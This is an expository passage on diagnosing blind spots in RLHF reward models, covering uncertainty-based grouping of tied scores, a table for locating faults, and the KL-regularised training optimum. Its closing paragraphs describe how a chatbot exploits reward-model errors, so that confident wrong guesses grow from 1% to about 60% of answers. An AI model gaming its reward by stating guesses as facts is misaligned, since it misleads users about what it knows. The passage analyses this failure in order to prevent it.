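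Treating small gaps as ties helps, but a wider tolerance also hides real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues show that if the irrelevant part is spread evenly over its range, the average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, with a tolerance of two thirds of a step. Rounding the scores to the correct levels would make both measures perfect.

In practice, nobody knows where the levels are. The algorithm runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, estimates the model's uncertainty from the spread of the scores, and groups responses accordingly. In training runs evaluated on instruction following and mathematics, grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the original ones and often much better. But the method deliberately merges responses, so groups that are too wide would create new blind spots.

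### Missing information and wrong weights

As with an agent, the frozen-encoder test can show whether the encoder or the head is at fault. For a reward model, the labels and the use of a single score are also possible causes:

| Location of the fault | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators split evenly, but agree once someone points out the difference |
| Encoder | A new head fails on the frozen encoder, even with reliable labels |
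| Head's weights | A new head on the same encoder ranks the pair correctly |
| The use of a single score | Each annotator is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle |

More careful annotation can fix faulty labels, but it won't help if the fault is in the head. Cyclic preferences require a model that can represent different groups of people separately. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by changing only the head's weights for length and hedging, which suggests that the fault lies in those weights. For a wrong date in a long answer, any of the first three faults is plausible.

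### How far the comparison with agents goes

The main ideas about agents also apply well to reward models. Both can merge inputs that need different treatment, and in both a probe can read information that the output doesn't use. The most direct test of either is to change one fact in the input and keep the rest the same.

Defining a conflict as the lack of a shared acceptable action works less well for reward models, because they don't choose actions and a prompt can have many acceptable responses, some slightly better than others. An auditor therefore has to decide how reliably people must prefer one response before a reward model's failure to rank it higher counts as a blind spot.

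People also disagree about responses in a way they wouldn't about stopping for an ambulance. Suppose half of users prefer a blunt answer 90% of the time and the other half prefer a gentle one 90% of the time. The overall preference is 50%, so a reward model that scores both answers equally predicts it perfectly and has zero excess loss, even though it doesn't capture something every user cares about.

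The biggest difference is that a chatbot trains on the reward model's mistakes. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting chatbot and $\tau$ the strength of this penalty. The best possible chatbot under the reward $r$ is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

If two responses get exactly the same score, their relative frequency doesn't change, so a complete merge neither discourages nor favours the worse response. A faint signal is also more useful here than it was to the driving agent. With $\tau=0.2$, a score gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 1.6.

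The danger comes when the worse response has another feature that raises its score. A chatbot that states a guess as a fact avoids the penalty for hedging, and if the reward model can't detect that the guess is wrong, nothing offsets the gain. Suppose 1% of the starting chatbot's answers are confident guesses, and the reward model wrongly scores them 1 point higher than every other answer. With $\tau=0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a confident guess by $e^{5}\approx 148$, so their share of answers rises from 1% to about 60%.
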